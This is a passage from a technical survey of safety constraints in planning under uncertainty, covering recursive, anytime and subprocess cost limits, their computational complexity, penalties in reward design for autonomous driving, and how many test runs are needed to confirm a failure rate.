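$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \ \text{ for every step } k\Big) = 1$$

A car's fuel tank is one example. A car can run out of fuel even if its average consumption is within the limit. The limit has to hold at every step because refuelling counts as a negative cost, so a trip could end within its budget even though the tank ran dry on the way.

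The agent has to remember how much of its budget it has used. Suppose a delivery van starts with one unit of charge, and the first part of its trip has a 50% chance of using it. On the second part, driving fast uses one unit and driving slowly uses none. A driver who ignores the gauge must always drive slowly to avoid running out, while one who checks it can drive fast if the charge remains, which happens half the time. McMahan and Zhu show that ignoring past costs can make a policy arbitrarily worse, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

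Their solution adds the accumulated cost to the state. Working forwards from the start, the planner lists every pair of state and accumulated cost that the agent could reach. At each pair, it keeps only the actions that cannot exceed the budget at the next step. Any ordinary MDP planner can then find the best policy that uses only these actions. Some of these actions may lead to a dead end where every further action would exceed the budget, so the planner gives dead ends a value of minus infinity. As with recursive constraints, a deterministic policy is always good enough.

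The list of costs can become very long. McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-hard by showing that it includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets them is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu therefore also consider policies that may exceed the budget slightly. If no single cost is too large, their algorithm finds such a policy in polynomial time, and its return is at least as high as that of the best policy that stays within budget.

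An anytime constraint cannot express a 5% limit for the mining robot. If a wreck counts as 1, any budget below 1 forbids every possible wreck, which again leaves only C. An anytime constraint with a budget of 0.1 would therefore forbid A, which a recursive limit of 10% would permit. Like a guaranteed minimum return, an anytime constraint suits resources that the agent can count exactly, such as fuel. It is much less useful for collisions, which a planner can rarely rule out completely.

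### A limit renewed at every state

An allowance that only shrinks makes sense for a single mission but not for a service that runs for years. A mining robot that took a 1% risk at each new deposit would exhaust a recursive budget of 5% after five deposits. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, instead give every state $s$ its own limit $\theta(s)$ and ignore past costs. After every reachable history, the expected discounted cost from then on must satisfy

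$$V_C^{\pi}(h_t) \le \theta(s_t)$$

One example is a robot that enters a narrow passage near people. The risk from that point on should be acceptable whatever the robot has done before. Another is an online service that must not enter a congested state from which it would probably miss its reliability targets.

This rule makes memory necessary even when the agent observes the state. Suppose an agent starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability and always moves to $s_3$, where it can do nothing or take an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost limit is 0 for $s_1$ and 1 for $s_2$ and $s_3$. A stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, must do nothing at $s_3$ because the action would exceed the limit for $s_1$. A policy that also uses the starting state can take the action whenever the agent started in $s_2$, which earns $\gamma/2$ on average.

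Finding the best stationary policy is also NP-hard, even if the planner accepts a small loss of reward and small violations. Gan and Mandal prove this using 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. They turn each variable into a state with one action for true and one for false. Several clauses lead to the same state, and a stationary policy must act the same way there regardless of which clause led to it, just as a variable has the same value in every clause. A near-optimal stationary policy would therefore show whether the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

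Surprisingly, the problem becomes easier when the policy may use memory. Gan and Mandal's method, value-set iteration, works as follows:

1. For every state, the planner starts with a square that contains all conceivable pairs of expected reward and expected cost.
2. It removes the pairs that break the state's limit, and the pairs that no choice of actions could produce from the pairs still available at the next states.
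3. It repeats this step until nothing changes. The remaining pairs are those that some permitted policy can achieve.
4. At the starting state, it chooses the pair with the highest reward as its target. At each step, it finds action probabilities and a new target for each possible next state that together produce the current target.

The target replaces the whole history, so the agent has to remember only two numbers. The planner rounds the sets to a grid to make the calculation finite. For a fixed discount factor, it can then find a policy in polynomial time whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best and which exceeds each limit by at most $\delta$.

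A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. With $\gamma = 0.95$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the grid has about 64 million points per state, and each additional type of cost adds a dimension. The published code avoids checking every point, but Gan and Mandal show results only for a problem with 4 states and 5 actions.

Applying this rule to the mining robot means treating its beliefs as states, leaving the cost undiscounted, and counting the 10% risk of a gamble when the robot takes it. With a limit of 5% at every belief, A and B both fail. The fair coin toss passes because the expected future cost is 5% before the toss, and afterwards the robot has either already taken the risk or will never take it.

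| Where the limit applies | A | B | Coin toss | C | Best mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, at the start only | no | yes | yes | yes | 41.25 |
| Recursive constraint | no | no | no | yes | 37.5 |
| Anytime constraint (no wreck on any run) | no | no | no | yes | 37.5 |
| Subprocess constraint | no | no | yes | yes | 41.25 |

Because the plan includes a coin toss, the phrase "renewed limit" needs care. If the coin lands tails and the safe attempt then misses, the plan is to continue with C. A robot that instead replans with a fresh limit of 5% will toss the coin again. Doing this after every miss raises its mean return to 41.7, but it also raises the probability of a wreck to 6.25%, which breaks the limit it had at the start. The agent must therefore keep to its targets instead of replanning.

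### When averaging over histories is fair

The strongest argument for a limit that applies only at the start is that the histories it averages over may all happen. Suppose a mining company works 1,000 deposits a year and has a budget for 50 replacement robots. If every robot tosses the coin, the company loses about 50 robots and gains 3,750 units of return over policy C. The robots that take the risk exceed their share of the budget and the others stay under theirs, but the same company pays for all of them. A recursive constraint on each robot would give up this gain for no benefit the company cares about.

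Even then, the limit controls only the average, and the company would lose more than 50 robots in nearly half of all years. If the company cannot buy more robots, it needs an anytime budget for the whole fleet, under which all robots switch to C when the spares run out.

When a single rover explores a single cave, a "rocky" reading rules out a clear one, and the low damage that a clear reading would have brought cannot repair the wheels. Chong and colleagues quote a definition of time consistency by Shapiro that captures this objection by requiring that decisions not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen. The objection is more serious when the harm falls on people, as with the crews near the mining robots.

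Limits that still hold during execution also have a practical advantage. Most robots replan, so a plan is misleading if it depends on the robot later ignoring its budget. A designer who wants to average over histories should make the robot either keep its original plan or use the adjusted limit when it replans.

Recursive constraints can give a designer a reason to withhold information from the rover, a weakness that resembles the problem with the two-handed robot. Without a sensor reading, tunnel A has an expected cost of exactly 5, which the rule permits. With the reading, the rover may have to turn away. A designer who wants the reward from tunnel A could therefore get it by switching off the sensor, which would not reduce the damage. A limit on average cost at the start gives no such incentive, because a planner can always ignore extra information.

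### Which formulations are time-consistent

Almost any formulation becomes time-consistent if the agent carries the right information, so it is more useful to compare what the agent must carry and whether that information depends on histories that did not happen. Such dependence allows a rover to act recklessly or a lottery winner to squander the winnings. For CVaR, the agent must carry a target for the return, since tracking a risk level instead leads to the decomposition error. Carpentier and colleagues prove the entries for chance and expected-cost constraints, and Ho and colleagues prove the one for recursive constraints. The other entries follow from the definitions and from the mining robot's behaviour.

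| Formulation | Consistent if the agent replans with the original numbers? | What the agent must carry | Do histories that did not happen matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty or fixed weights | yes | nothing | no |
| Entropic risk of the discounted return | no | number of steps taken | no |
| Recursive entropic risk | yes | nothing | no |
| CVaR of the return | no | remaining target | yes |
| Guaranteed minimum return | no | remaining distance to the floor | no |
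| Safe reachability over beliefs | no | number of steps left | no |
| Chance constraint | no | adjusted risk limit | yes |
| Expected-cost constraint | no | adjusted cost limit | yes |
| Recursive constraint | no | remaining allowance | no |
| Anytime constraint | no | cost so far | no |
| Subprocess constraint | no | target reward and cost | yes |

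## How hard each model is to solve

Many formulations guarantee that the safety constraint holds during execution only if the agent tracks an extra number, such as its remaining allowance. The planner must then plan for every combination of state and number, which can make an easy problem very hard.

Computer scientists measure difficulty by how fast the work grows with the length of a problem's written description. Four terms cover most of the results:

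- An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube.
- A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem.
- PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as all of these, and probably harder than anything in NP.
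- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every case correctly, whatever its time and memory.

All four describe the worst case, so a planner may still solve the cases that matter to a designer quickly.

### Averages and observed states

When the agent sees the state, maximising an average is easy. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, restate a linear program for reaching a target at the lowest expected cost. It has one unknown $x_s$ for each state outside the target, and one inequality for each action available there:

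$$\max \sum_s x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_s \le w(a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{s'}$$

Here $w(a)$ is the cost of action $a$, and $x$ is 0 at the target. In the solution, each unknown takes the largest value the best action allows, which is the lowest expected cost from the corresponding state. Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time. A penalty for harm changes only the numbers in the program, so the program is no harder to solve.

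A limit on expected cost adds one constraint per budget to the linear program over occupation measures, so this problem can also be solved in polynomial time. But the solution may require the agent to choose actions at random. If the policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current state, the problem becomes NP-hard. Feinberg proved this in 2000 by showing that it includes the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to find a route that visits every node of a graph exactly once and returns to its start.

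A small example shows the connection. An agent moves between $n$ towns and earns 1 whenever it is at home, including at the start. A deterministic policy takes the same road out of a town every time. If it returns home after $k$ steps, it therefore returns every $k$ steps, and its discounted return is

$$1 + \gamma^k + \gamma^{2k} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^k}$$

Now suppose that each visit home also costs 1 and the budget is $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. A policy that returns home in fewer than $n$ steps exceeds the budget, and one that never returns earns only 1. The agent can earn a reward equal to the budget only by returning after exactly $n$ steps, having passed through every town once. With four towns and a discount factor of 1/2, for example, the budget is 16/15, or about 1.07, while a loop through three towns costs 8/7, or about 1.14.

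An agent that is allowed to randomise can often use up the budget without such a tour, by choosing at random between a short loop and a route that never gets back to the start. Banning randomisation therefore makes planning harder and also lowers the return.

A model that limits the probability of entering a failure state is as easy to solve as one that limits expected cost, provided that the state records whether a failure has already happened. That record at most doubles the number of states. The problem is harder when the agent has to reach each of several regions with its own minimum probability. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) shows that this problem is PSPACE-hard, because the agent may have to remember which regions it has already visited, and ten regions give 1,024 combinations. The problem can again be solved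 in polynomial time if each region lies inside the next.

### Subset sums and the odds of staying within a budget

A limit on the probability of exceeding a budget is much harder to handle than a limit on the average. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) shows that the problem is hard even when there are no decisions to make.

Suppose a fixed plan has four steps that may add costs of 3, 5, 6 and 7, each with probability 1/2. The 16 possible outcomes correspond to the 16 subsets of these numbers, and all are equally likely. Eight subsets add up to at most 10, so the plan stays within a budget of 10 with probability 8/16. Seven add up to at most 9, so the probability is 7/16 for a budget of 9. The difference is 1/16, so exactly one subset adds up to 10, namely 3 and 7.

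A fast method for computing such probabilities for long lists could therefore also solve the subset-sum problem, an NP-hard problem which is to decide whether some of the given numbers add up to a target. Computing the probabilities is probably even harder, because it amounts to counting subsets instead of finding one.

The problem becomes PSPACE-hard when the agent can make decisions. Haase and Kiefer start from a game in which the agent and an opponent take turns accepting or rejecting the next number on a list. The agent wins if the accepted numbers add up to exactly $T$. Deciding whether the agent can always win is PSPACE-hard. They then make the opponent's choices random, so the agent can win with probability 1 only if it can win whatever the opponent does.

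Under a budget, the agent is penalized for going over $T$ but not for falling short, so Haase and Kiefer give it a reason to spend. Each unit of cost brings a tiny chance that the run ends immediately, which counts as a success if the total is within the budget. A run that reaches the end of the list counts as a failure. The agent then does best by spending as much as the budget allows, so it aims for exactly $T$, as in the original game.

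This proof covers problems in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. If the agent can return and the requirement may combine several conditions on the total cost, Haase and Kiefer prove that every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. They leave open whether this also holds for a single budget.

### Counting the extra states

The proofs rely on long, exact numbers. If the numbers are small, the planner can add the running total to the state. Randour and colleagues make one copy of each state for every total from 0 to the budget $\ell$, and one more for all totals above it, which gives $\ell + 2$ copies. Staying within the budget then means reaching the target in a copy whose total is at most $\ell$, which is an easy problem on the larger model.

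An example from Haase and Kiefer is small enough to count. The model has three states: a start, a middle and an end. The first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. At the middle, the agent chooses between a certain cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. With a budget of 5, there are 3 × 7 = 21 combinations of state and total, but only six can occur:

- the start with a total of 0
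- the middle with a total of 1 or 3
- the end with a total of 2, 4 or more than 5

The best policy chooses the certain cost after a first cost of 1 and the gamble after a first cost of 3. It stays within the budget 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a policy that ignores the first cost.

A larger model with 10,000 states and a budget of 1,000 euros, counted in whole euros, has about 10 million combinations of state and budget level. Counting in cents raises this to about a billion, although each amount is only two digits longer. Computer scientists call such an algorithm pseudo-polynomial, because its running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers but not in the number of digits. Each additional budget multiplies the number of copies, so two budgets of 1,000 euros, counted in whole euros, require about a million copies of each state.

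Discounting makes exact cost totals impractical to track, so planners have to round them. If each of 30 steps costs 0 or 1, there are 31 possible totals without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.95, every sequence of costs gives a different total, so there are $2^{30}$, or about a billion.

Lu and Yi's certificates for budget limits round every cost up, and their paper gives formulas for how fine the grid must be. For a discount factor of 0.95, a budget of 1 and costs of at most 1 per step, their settings give 217 time steps and 2,561 values of the remaining budget, so each state has about 556,000 copies. A second budget of the same size would raise that to about 1.4 billion. These figures assume that the designer accepts losing at least about 0.003 in return, and greater accuracy needs a finer grid.

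This makes the hardness results for a single budget less important in practice. A company that limits repair costs to roughly 1,000 euros loses little by rounding to whole euros, and a modern computer can handle 10 million states. The results matter more for a designer who has several budgets, or a model already close to the limit of what the computer can store.

### Floors and risk measures

A guaranteed limit on its own is easy to plan for. If every step has a positive cost, an agent that wants a guarantee has no reason to visit a state twice, because an adversary who could force one loop could force it forever. With $n$ states, the planner therefore needs to look at most $n$ steps ahead. Randour and colleagues compute the lowest total cost that the agent can guarantee within one step, two steps and so on, which takes polynomial time.

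Finding the best average alone is just as easy, but finding the best average that also meets a guarantee is NP-hard. For example, the commuter with the one-hour deadline needs no memory to plan for the deadline or the average alone, but has to count delayed trains to do well on both. As with a budget, adding the elapsed time to the state gives a pseudo-polynomial algorithm.

Even when states are observed, Randour and colleagues connect thresholds on a discounted sum to a problem that is not known to be decidable. Their algorithm answers correctly except when the best achievable value lies within a certain distance of the threshold, which the designer can make as small as they like. This is probably enough for engineering, since a designer can rarely justify a threshold to many decimal places.

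Planning is harder when costs can go down as well as up, as when a vehicle refuels. With several such costs, each with its own limit, it is undecidable whether a policy can meet every limit with its required probability, even if the agent observes the full state. A planner can avoid this by fixing a maximum number of steps.

Risk measures differ in what the policy must track besides the current state. For entropic risk, it must track only the step number, and only if the return is discounted, so polynomial-time approximation is possible. For value at risk (VaR), which is a percentile of the return, the policy must track the running total, which makes VaR hard to optimize for the same reason a budget is hard to enforce.

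CVaR also needs the running total, and the subset-sum example suggests that it is no easier to compute exactly. CVaR depends on the average shortfall below a target. In the example, the shortfalls of the 16 outcomes add up to 25 for a target of 9, 32 for a target of 10 and 40 for a target of 11. The total rises by 7 and then by 8, and the difference of 1 again shows that one subset adds up to exactly 10. A planner that could compute exact shortfalls quickly could therefore also solve the subset-sum problem quickly.

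### Hidden states

With hidden states, planning is hard even without a safety requirement. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is at most the number of states. The planner needs little memory because it can explore the tree of actions and observations one branch at a time and store only the current branch, but the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten actions and two observations, there are 8,000 branches after three steps and about $10^{26}$ after twenty.

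A POMDP with a safety limit is at least as hard to solve in general as an ordinary POMDP, because a limit loose enough to exclude nothing leaves an ordinary POMDP. If the number of steps is a fixed constant, an ordinary POMDP is easy because the tree has polynomial size. But Khonji, Jasour and Williams showed in 2019 that finding the best deterministic policy is still NP-hard in this case with a limit on expected cost or on the probability of failure.

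The knapsack problem, which is also used to prove that anytime constraints are NP-hard, helps explain why. Suppose the agent first observes one of $n$ equally likely situations. In situation $i$, it can either do nothing or take an action with reward $v_i$ and cost $w_i$. A deterministic policy is then a list of situations in which to act, and the planner has to find the list with the highest total reward whose total cost is within the limit. This argument doesn't depend on hidden states, so it also applies to deterministic policies in an MDP.

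Knapsack problems are easy to approximate, and Khonji, Jasour and Williams found that these planning problems are too when the horizon is constant. Their algorithm then computes near-optimal deterministic policies in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. The algorithm suits a planner that looks a few steps ahead and then replans, although such a planner faces the problems that come with changing limits during execution.

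With no limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. This holds even for an agent that receives no observations and has to commit to a sequence of actions. Wang and colleagues say they require a maximum horizon in safe reachability because the problem is undecidable without one.

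Whether any policy meets an exact threshold on the discounted return is also undecidable, but here a planner can approximate the best value because distant rewards contribute little. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards after the first 90 steps contribute less than 1% of the largest possible return. An undiscounted probability of ever failing has no such cutoff, because a policy may take risks arbitrarily late.

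A solver can still provide bounds for such undiscounted problems. *Fast planning under uncertainty with explicit operational and safety guarantees* (Rossi, Pinto and colleagues, 2025), a project poster from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes an algorithm that computes lower and upper bounds on the highest probability of reaching a target. The lower bound converges to the true value, so if some policy exceeds the required probability, the solver will eventually confirm it. If no policy does, the solver may run forever without an answer, because the upper bound need not converge.

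Some hidden facts never change during a run, like the type of ore in front of the mining robot. Randour and colleagues treat each possibility as a separate environment and require one policy to work in all of them. Several questions that are undecidable for POMDPs are decidable in this special case.

In one example, a commuter does not know whether there is a train strike or an accident on the highway. The commuter wants a 95% chance of arriving within 40 minutes if there is no strike, 50 minutes if there is only a strike, and 75 minutes if there is both a strike and an accident. A suitable policy is to wait for the train at most twice, then go home for the car, and leave the highway after failing twice to make progress.

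The safety requirement is also stricter than a limit on average risk. On type 2 ore, policy A (mine for type 1 at once) always wrecks the mining robot, and policy B (one safe attempt, then mine for type 1) wrecks it 40% of the time. The policies' overall failure rates of 10% and 4% are low only because type 2 ore is rare.

### Sets of possible states

To guarantee a minimum return, the planner tracks sets of possible states instead of beliefs. A model with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets, so the mining robot's seven-state model has 127, and a model with 30 states has over a billion.

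Chatterjee and colleagues list only six sets that can occur for the mining robot. One contains both types of ore, and the other five each contain a single known state. Their general bound for this model is about 110 rounds of calculation, but three are enough. The exponential bound is therefore a poor guide to small problems with informative observations. It is more relevant when the agent remains uncertain about many independent facts.

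To enforce a limit on the probability of failure, a planner must track full beliefs and the amount of risk the agent may still take. That amount can be any number between 0 and 1, so the planner cannot list every combination of belief and remaining risk in advance. RAO* and similar planners therefore cover only the histories they have explored.

### Published problem sizes and run times

The table shows what each model adds to the state, how hard the model is to solve when the agent observes the state, and an example of a published test. "With lots" means the agent may randomise.

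| Model | Added to the state | Difficulty with observed states | Example of a published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | nothing | polynomial | any ordinary solver applies |
| Entropic risk | step number, if discounted | polynomial to approximate | – |
| CVaR | remaining target | pseudo-polynomial for undiscounted whole numbers | – |
| Guaranteed minimum with best mean | remaining distance to the floor | NP-hard, pseudo-polynomial for path lengths; exact discounted case open | G-POMCP, hidden states: 10,207 states, 184 s of preparation, 0.8 s per action |
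| Safe reachability, thresholds on states | whether an unsafe state has occurred | polynomial with lots | – |
| Safe reachability, thresholds on beliefs | steps left | the belief is certain, so no risk is left to limit | OPPS, hidden states: 36 cells and five obstacles, about 9 minutes |
| Limit on entering failure states | whether a failure has occurred | polynomial with lots, NP-hard without | RAlph, observed states: 6.5 million states |
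| Limit on exceeding a budget or missing a floor | running total | PSPACE-hard, pseudo-polynomial without discounting | RAMCP, hidden states: 67,584 states, 5 s for the first action, 0.1 s for each later one |
| Limit on expected cost | nothing | polynomial with lots, NP-hard without | point-based methods, hidden states: thousands of states |
| Anytime constraint | cost so far | NP-hard | – |
| Full trade-off | nothing | one ordinary problem for each corner weight | OLSAR, hidden states: 20 states, 291 minutes |

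The run times do not show which model is faster to solve. OLSAR computed policies for every weighting of the objectives before the agent started, while RAMCP planned one action at a time. RAMCP's five seconds was also a preset limit, not the time it needed to finish.

The number of states is also a weak measure of difficulty. RAlph could handle millions of states partly because the agent could observe them, and it gave up formal guarantees to do so. OPPS did not cover some observations and relied on replanning. The teams used different computers, in some cases years apart.

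In a poster promoting a rival model, recursive constraints, Rossi and colleagues describe constrained POMDPs as "Not scalable without many assumptions", but they give no measurements to support this. The tests on continuous problems suggest that the claim is too harsh if a designer will accept a limit that holds only after a long enough search. The claim is more accurate if the limit has to hold whenever the search stops.

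A fair comparison would run several formulations on the same problems and the same computer, and report the time for each. No published study seems to do this for more than a few formulations. Ho and colleagues compared limits that apply only at the start with recursive limits on the same six problems, and He and colleagues compared limits on average cost with limits on CVaR for one robot. Both comparisons changed the algorithm as well as the formulation.

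Lu and Yi ran two formulations on the same power network with the same estimates of its behaviour. The planner controls a battery, and overloaded lines count as a cost. The first formulation, a chance constraint, allows the total discounted overload to exceed 0.3 with probability at most 15%. The second limits the expected total discounted overload to 0.045, which by Markov's inequality also keeps the probability of exceeding 0.3 to at most 15%.

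With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the chance-constrained planner found the best policy among its candidates in all 60 trials, with a return of 4.464. The expected-cost planner could not certify any policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. With a million samples, its return averaged 4.455, and a perfect model would have raised that average very little.

The formulation that is harder in theory therefore needed far less data here, mostly because Markov's inequality is a crude substitute for the real requirement. A designer who cared about average overload itself would have chosen a different budget and might not have had this problem. The loss of return was only about 0.2%. Lu and Yi's comparison measures data and return, not computing time.

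## Setting and checking the numbers

A planner can solve its problem exactly and the robot can still be unsafe if the safety limit is wrong or the model is inaccurate. It therefore matters whether a responsible person can choose the number in a safety requirement, whether a test can confirm that the robot meets it, and how much protection the requirement still gives if the model is wrong.

### Where the numbers come from

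| Number | Unit | Possible source | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight | reward per harmful event | a repair bill, or an accepted value per life saved | the same weight permits different risks in different models |
| Risk coefficient | one over the unit of reward | a person's choices between gambles | its effect changes with the units |
| Tail fraction | share of outcomes | how far the model might understate a disaster | it looks like a failure probability but is not one |
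| Return floor | money, time or another unit of return | a deadline, or a battery's capacity | one improbable outcome can make it unattainable |
| Failure probability | failures per run, trip or hour | accident records, or a regulator | few people have a feel for very small probabilities |
| Cost budget | units of the harm | an electricity bill, or a service contract | it ignores how the harm is spread over runs |

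Floors and budgets are probably the easiest to choose, because people already work with deadlines and bills. The risk coefficient is probably the hardest.

Some planners need two of these numbers. *RCSP* (2026), a navigation method for robots among moving obstacles, scores each velocity command by its average progress minus a weight times the CVaR of its risk, so the designer has to choose both a tail fraction and a penalty weight. If the risk is the inverse of the clearance, the weight has to convert inverse metres into progress towards the goal, and few people could say what its value should be.

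### Penalties in automated driving

The best evidence on how experts set penalties comes from Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 publications in which a car learns to drive from rewards, and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare the total reward for driving well but crashing halfway to the destination with the total for staying parked. The crash trip had the higher total in seven of the nine, so those rewards would favor driving over staying parked even if every trip ended in such a crash.

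For rewards that pass this test, Knox and colleagues calculate an indifference point. With $G$ for the total reward of a trip, it is the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked score the same:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a car receives a reward of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of success is 5/6, so a car that maximizes expected reward would drive at any crash risk below one in six. To lower that threshold to one in 1,000, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty from 50 to 9,990.

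Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often. The rewards came from research projects, one of them a racing game, so the results do not describe cars on the road. They do show that specialists can publish a penalty without noticing how much crashing it allows.

Knox and colleagues asked the research teams how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that replied had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the trained car behaved acceptably. A weight found this way may suit only the algorithm and training time used in those trials. Knox and colleagues argue that the designer could start with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The risk that a heavy penalty will teach an inexperienced car never to move is therefore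 a weak reason to keep the penalty light. It is even weaker in planning, where the agent has a model and does not need to crash in order to learn.

The risk a planner will actually take depends on its other options as well as its indifference point. At a penalty of 150, the mining robot would accept a 40% chance of a wreck if its only alternative were to do nothing. But it can also mine safely, so it refuses even a 10% chance at any penalty above 150.

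Muslimani and colleagues offer designers a different check, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A domain expert compares pairs of trips, and the coefficient measures how closely the reward's rankings match the expert's. Without ties, it is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. In a study with 11 practitioners, participants picked a reward that worked 41% more often when they saw this score. The score counts every pair equally, which is a drawback for safety. If 2 pairs out of 100 involve a crash and the reward misranks only those two, it still scores 0.96.

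In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned the eight reward weights of a simulated moon lander. Five worked without the score and changed the weights 50 times on average. Landers trained on their final weights touched down on the target in 20% of attempts. The six who saw the score made 44 changes and reached 63%. The standard error of the first group's average is also 20 percentage points, which implies that one person's weights nearly always worked and the other four's nearly never did. The groups are too small to give a precise estimate of the score's benefit, but the study suggests that skilled people often fail to turn a clear goal into weights.

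Listing unacceptable behaviour may be easier. For *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed rewards for simplified driving tasks. The researchers had no true reward to compare the designs with, so they counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions and leaving the track.

### Are limits easier to choose?

Moss and colleagues base their claim that failure limits are intuitive on existing practice in aviation and finance. That practice shows that institutions can work with such numbers, but not whether individual users can. The claim remains untested, since studies in which people set a failure limit are hard to find. Kushwaha and colleagues list spacecraft control, medical treatment and insolvency as areas for such limits, but note that the intensive-care research they cite motivates a limit without formally stating one. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning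 with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) leaves the choice of limit to "the designers or operators" and uses a 1% collision limit in its demonstration.

Experts can also choose poor limits. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, searched published planners for robots and cars that move among people and found no limit below 0.001. They estimate that human drivers keep the risk below 1 in 10 million for every ten seconds of driving. A car that only just met a limit of 0.001 over the same period would violate its safety constraint about every three hours.

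Still, this mistake is easier to notice than a bad penalty. Anyone can compare a probability of 0.001 with an accident record if the designer states the period it covers. A 0.001 chance of a violation every ten seconds adds up to a 30% chance over an hour. To evaluate the rewards in the ten papers they reviewed, Knox and colleagues had to write to researchers for missing details on nine of them.

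People also differ in how they respond to a known probability. In the pilot study *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), participants worked with a robot that either helped or disturbed them, with preset probabilities. Some adjusted their behaviour to the probability, while others were equally cautious throughout.

Instead of asking people for a number, a designer could infer it from their choices. But people tend to give rare bad events more weight than their probability warrants, as Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*. Suppose someone treats a 0.1% risk of a collision as if it were 1% and would pay 10 euros to avoid it. An algorithm that assumes the person used the real probability will conclude that avoiding a collision is worth 10,000 euros to them, when it is worth 1,000. In preliminary experiments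 on robots moving among people, Tung and colleagues obtained much better rewards from algorithms that allowed for this tendency. Whether a designer should correct for it is debatable, since the extra caution may be what the person wants.

Questionnaires do not use probabilities. *PATH* (2026) describes one for 15 people who drove a robot remotely over rough ground. Five questions covered their confidence and their preference for speed over safety, and the answers gave a score from 5 to 25. Such a score can rank operators by caution, but it does not correspond to any particular failure probability.

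Operators of online services limit small, frequent failures by setting a reliability target. The failures that the target permits form an error budget. For example, a target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Gan and Mandal describe how a service that has used up its budget may have to stop releasing changes and work on reliability. The first choice of target matters less here, because operators see its effects within weeks and can revise it. A company with one mining robot can't revise its limit this way, because it gets no such feedback before the robot is wrecked.

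### How many test runs are enough

Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 runs, and the robot completes $n$ independent test runs without failing. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be $0.999^n$. The tester can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower once that chance is at most 5%:

$$0.999^{n} \le 0.05 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

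The test therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. In general, the number needed is about 3 divided by the limit. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700. The robot must also be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in 2,000 runs, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure.

Stricter limits quickly become impossible to test on real machines. Confirming the 0.001% limit in the aircraft example by Ono and colleagues would take about 300,000 flights without a violation. Cheng and colleagues argue that cars need a limit of 1 in 100 million for every ten seconds, which would take about 95 years of nonstop driving to confirm. Simulation is faster, but it relies on a model that may be wrong.

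A small number of trials can check a predicted risk only roughly. For *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning* (2019), a small rotorcraft flew two paths ten times each. The predicted risks were 0.575 and 0.714, and the rotorcraft failed six and eight times, respectively. The paper concludes that the predictions closely match the real failure rates. However, six failures in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, and eight in ten with 44% to 97%, so the flights cannot confirm a close match or establish which path is riskier.

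The table compares this with other quantities. "Within 0.1" means that the 95% confidence interval extends 0.1 units either side of the estimate.

| What the tester wants to know | Approximate number of runs | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate is below 0.1% | 3,000 | no run fails |
| Average cost, within 0.1 | 400 | cost varies with a standard deviation of 1 |
| CVaR over the worst 1%, within 0.1 | at least 38,000 | standard deviation of 1 inside the tail |
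| Average damage, within 0.1 euros | 3.8 million | 10,000 euros of damage on one trip in 10,000 |
| No run ever falls below a floor | no number is enough | – |

Estimating an average takes few runs if every run contributes something, such as wear or electricity use. Estimating CVaR over the worst 1% takes at least a hundred times as many, because only one run in a hundred falls in the tail and the tester must also estimate where the tail begins.

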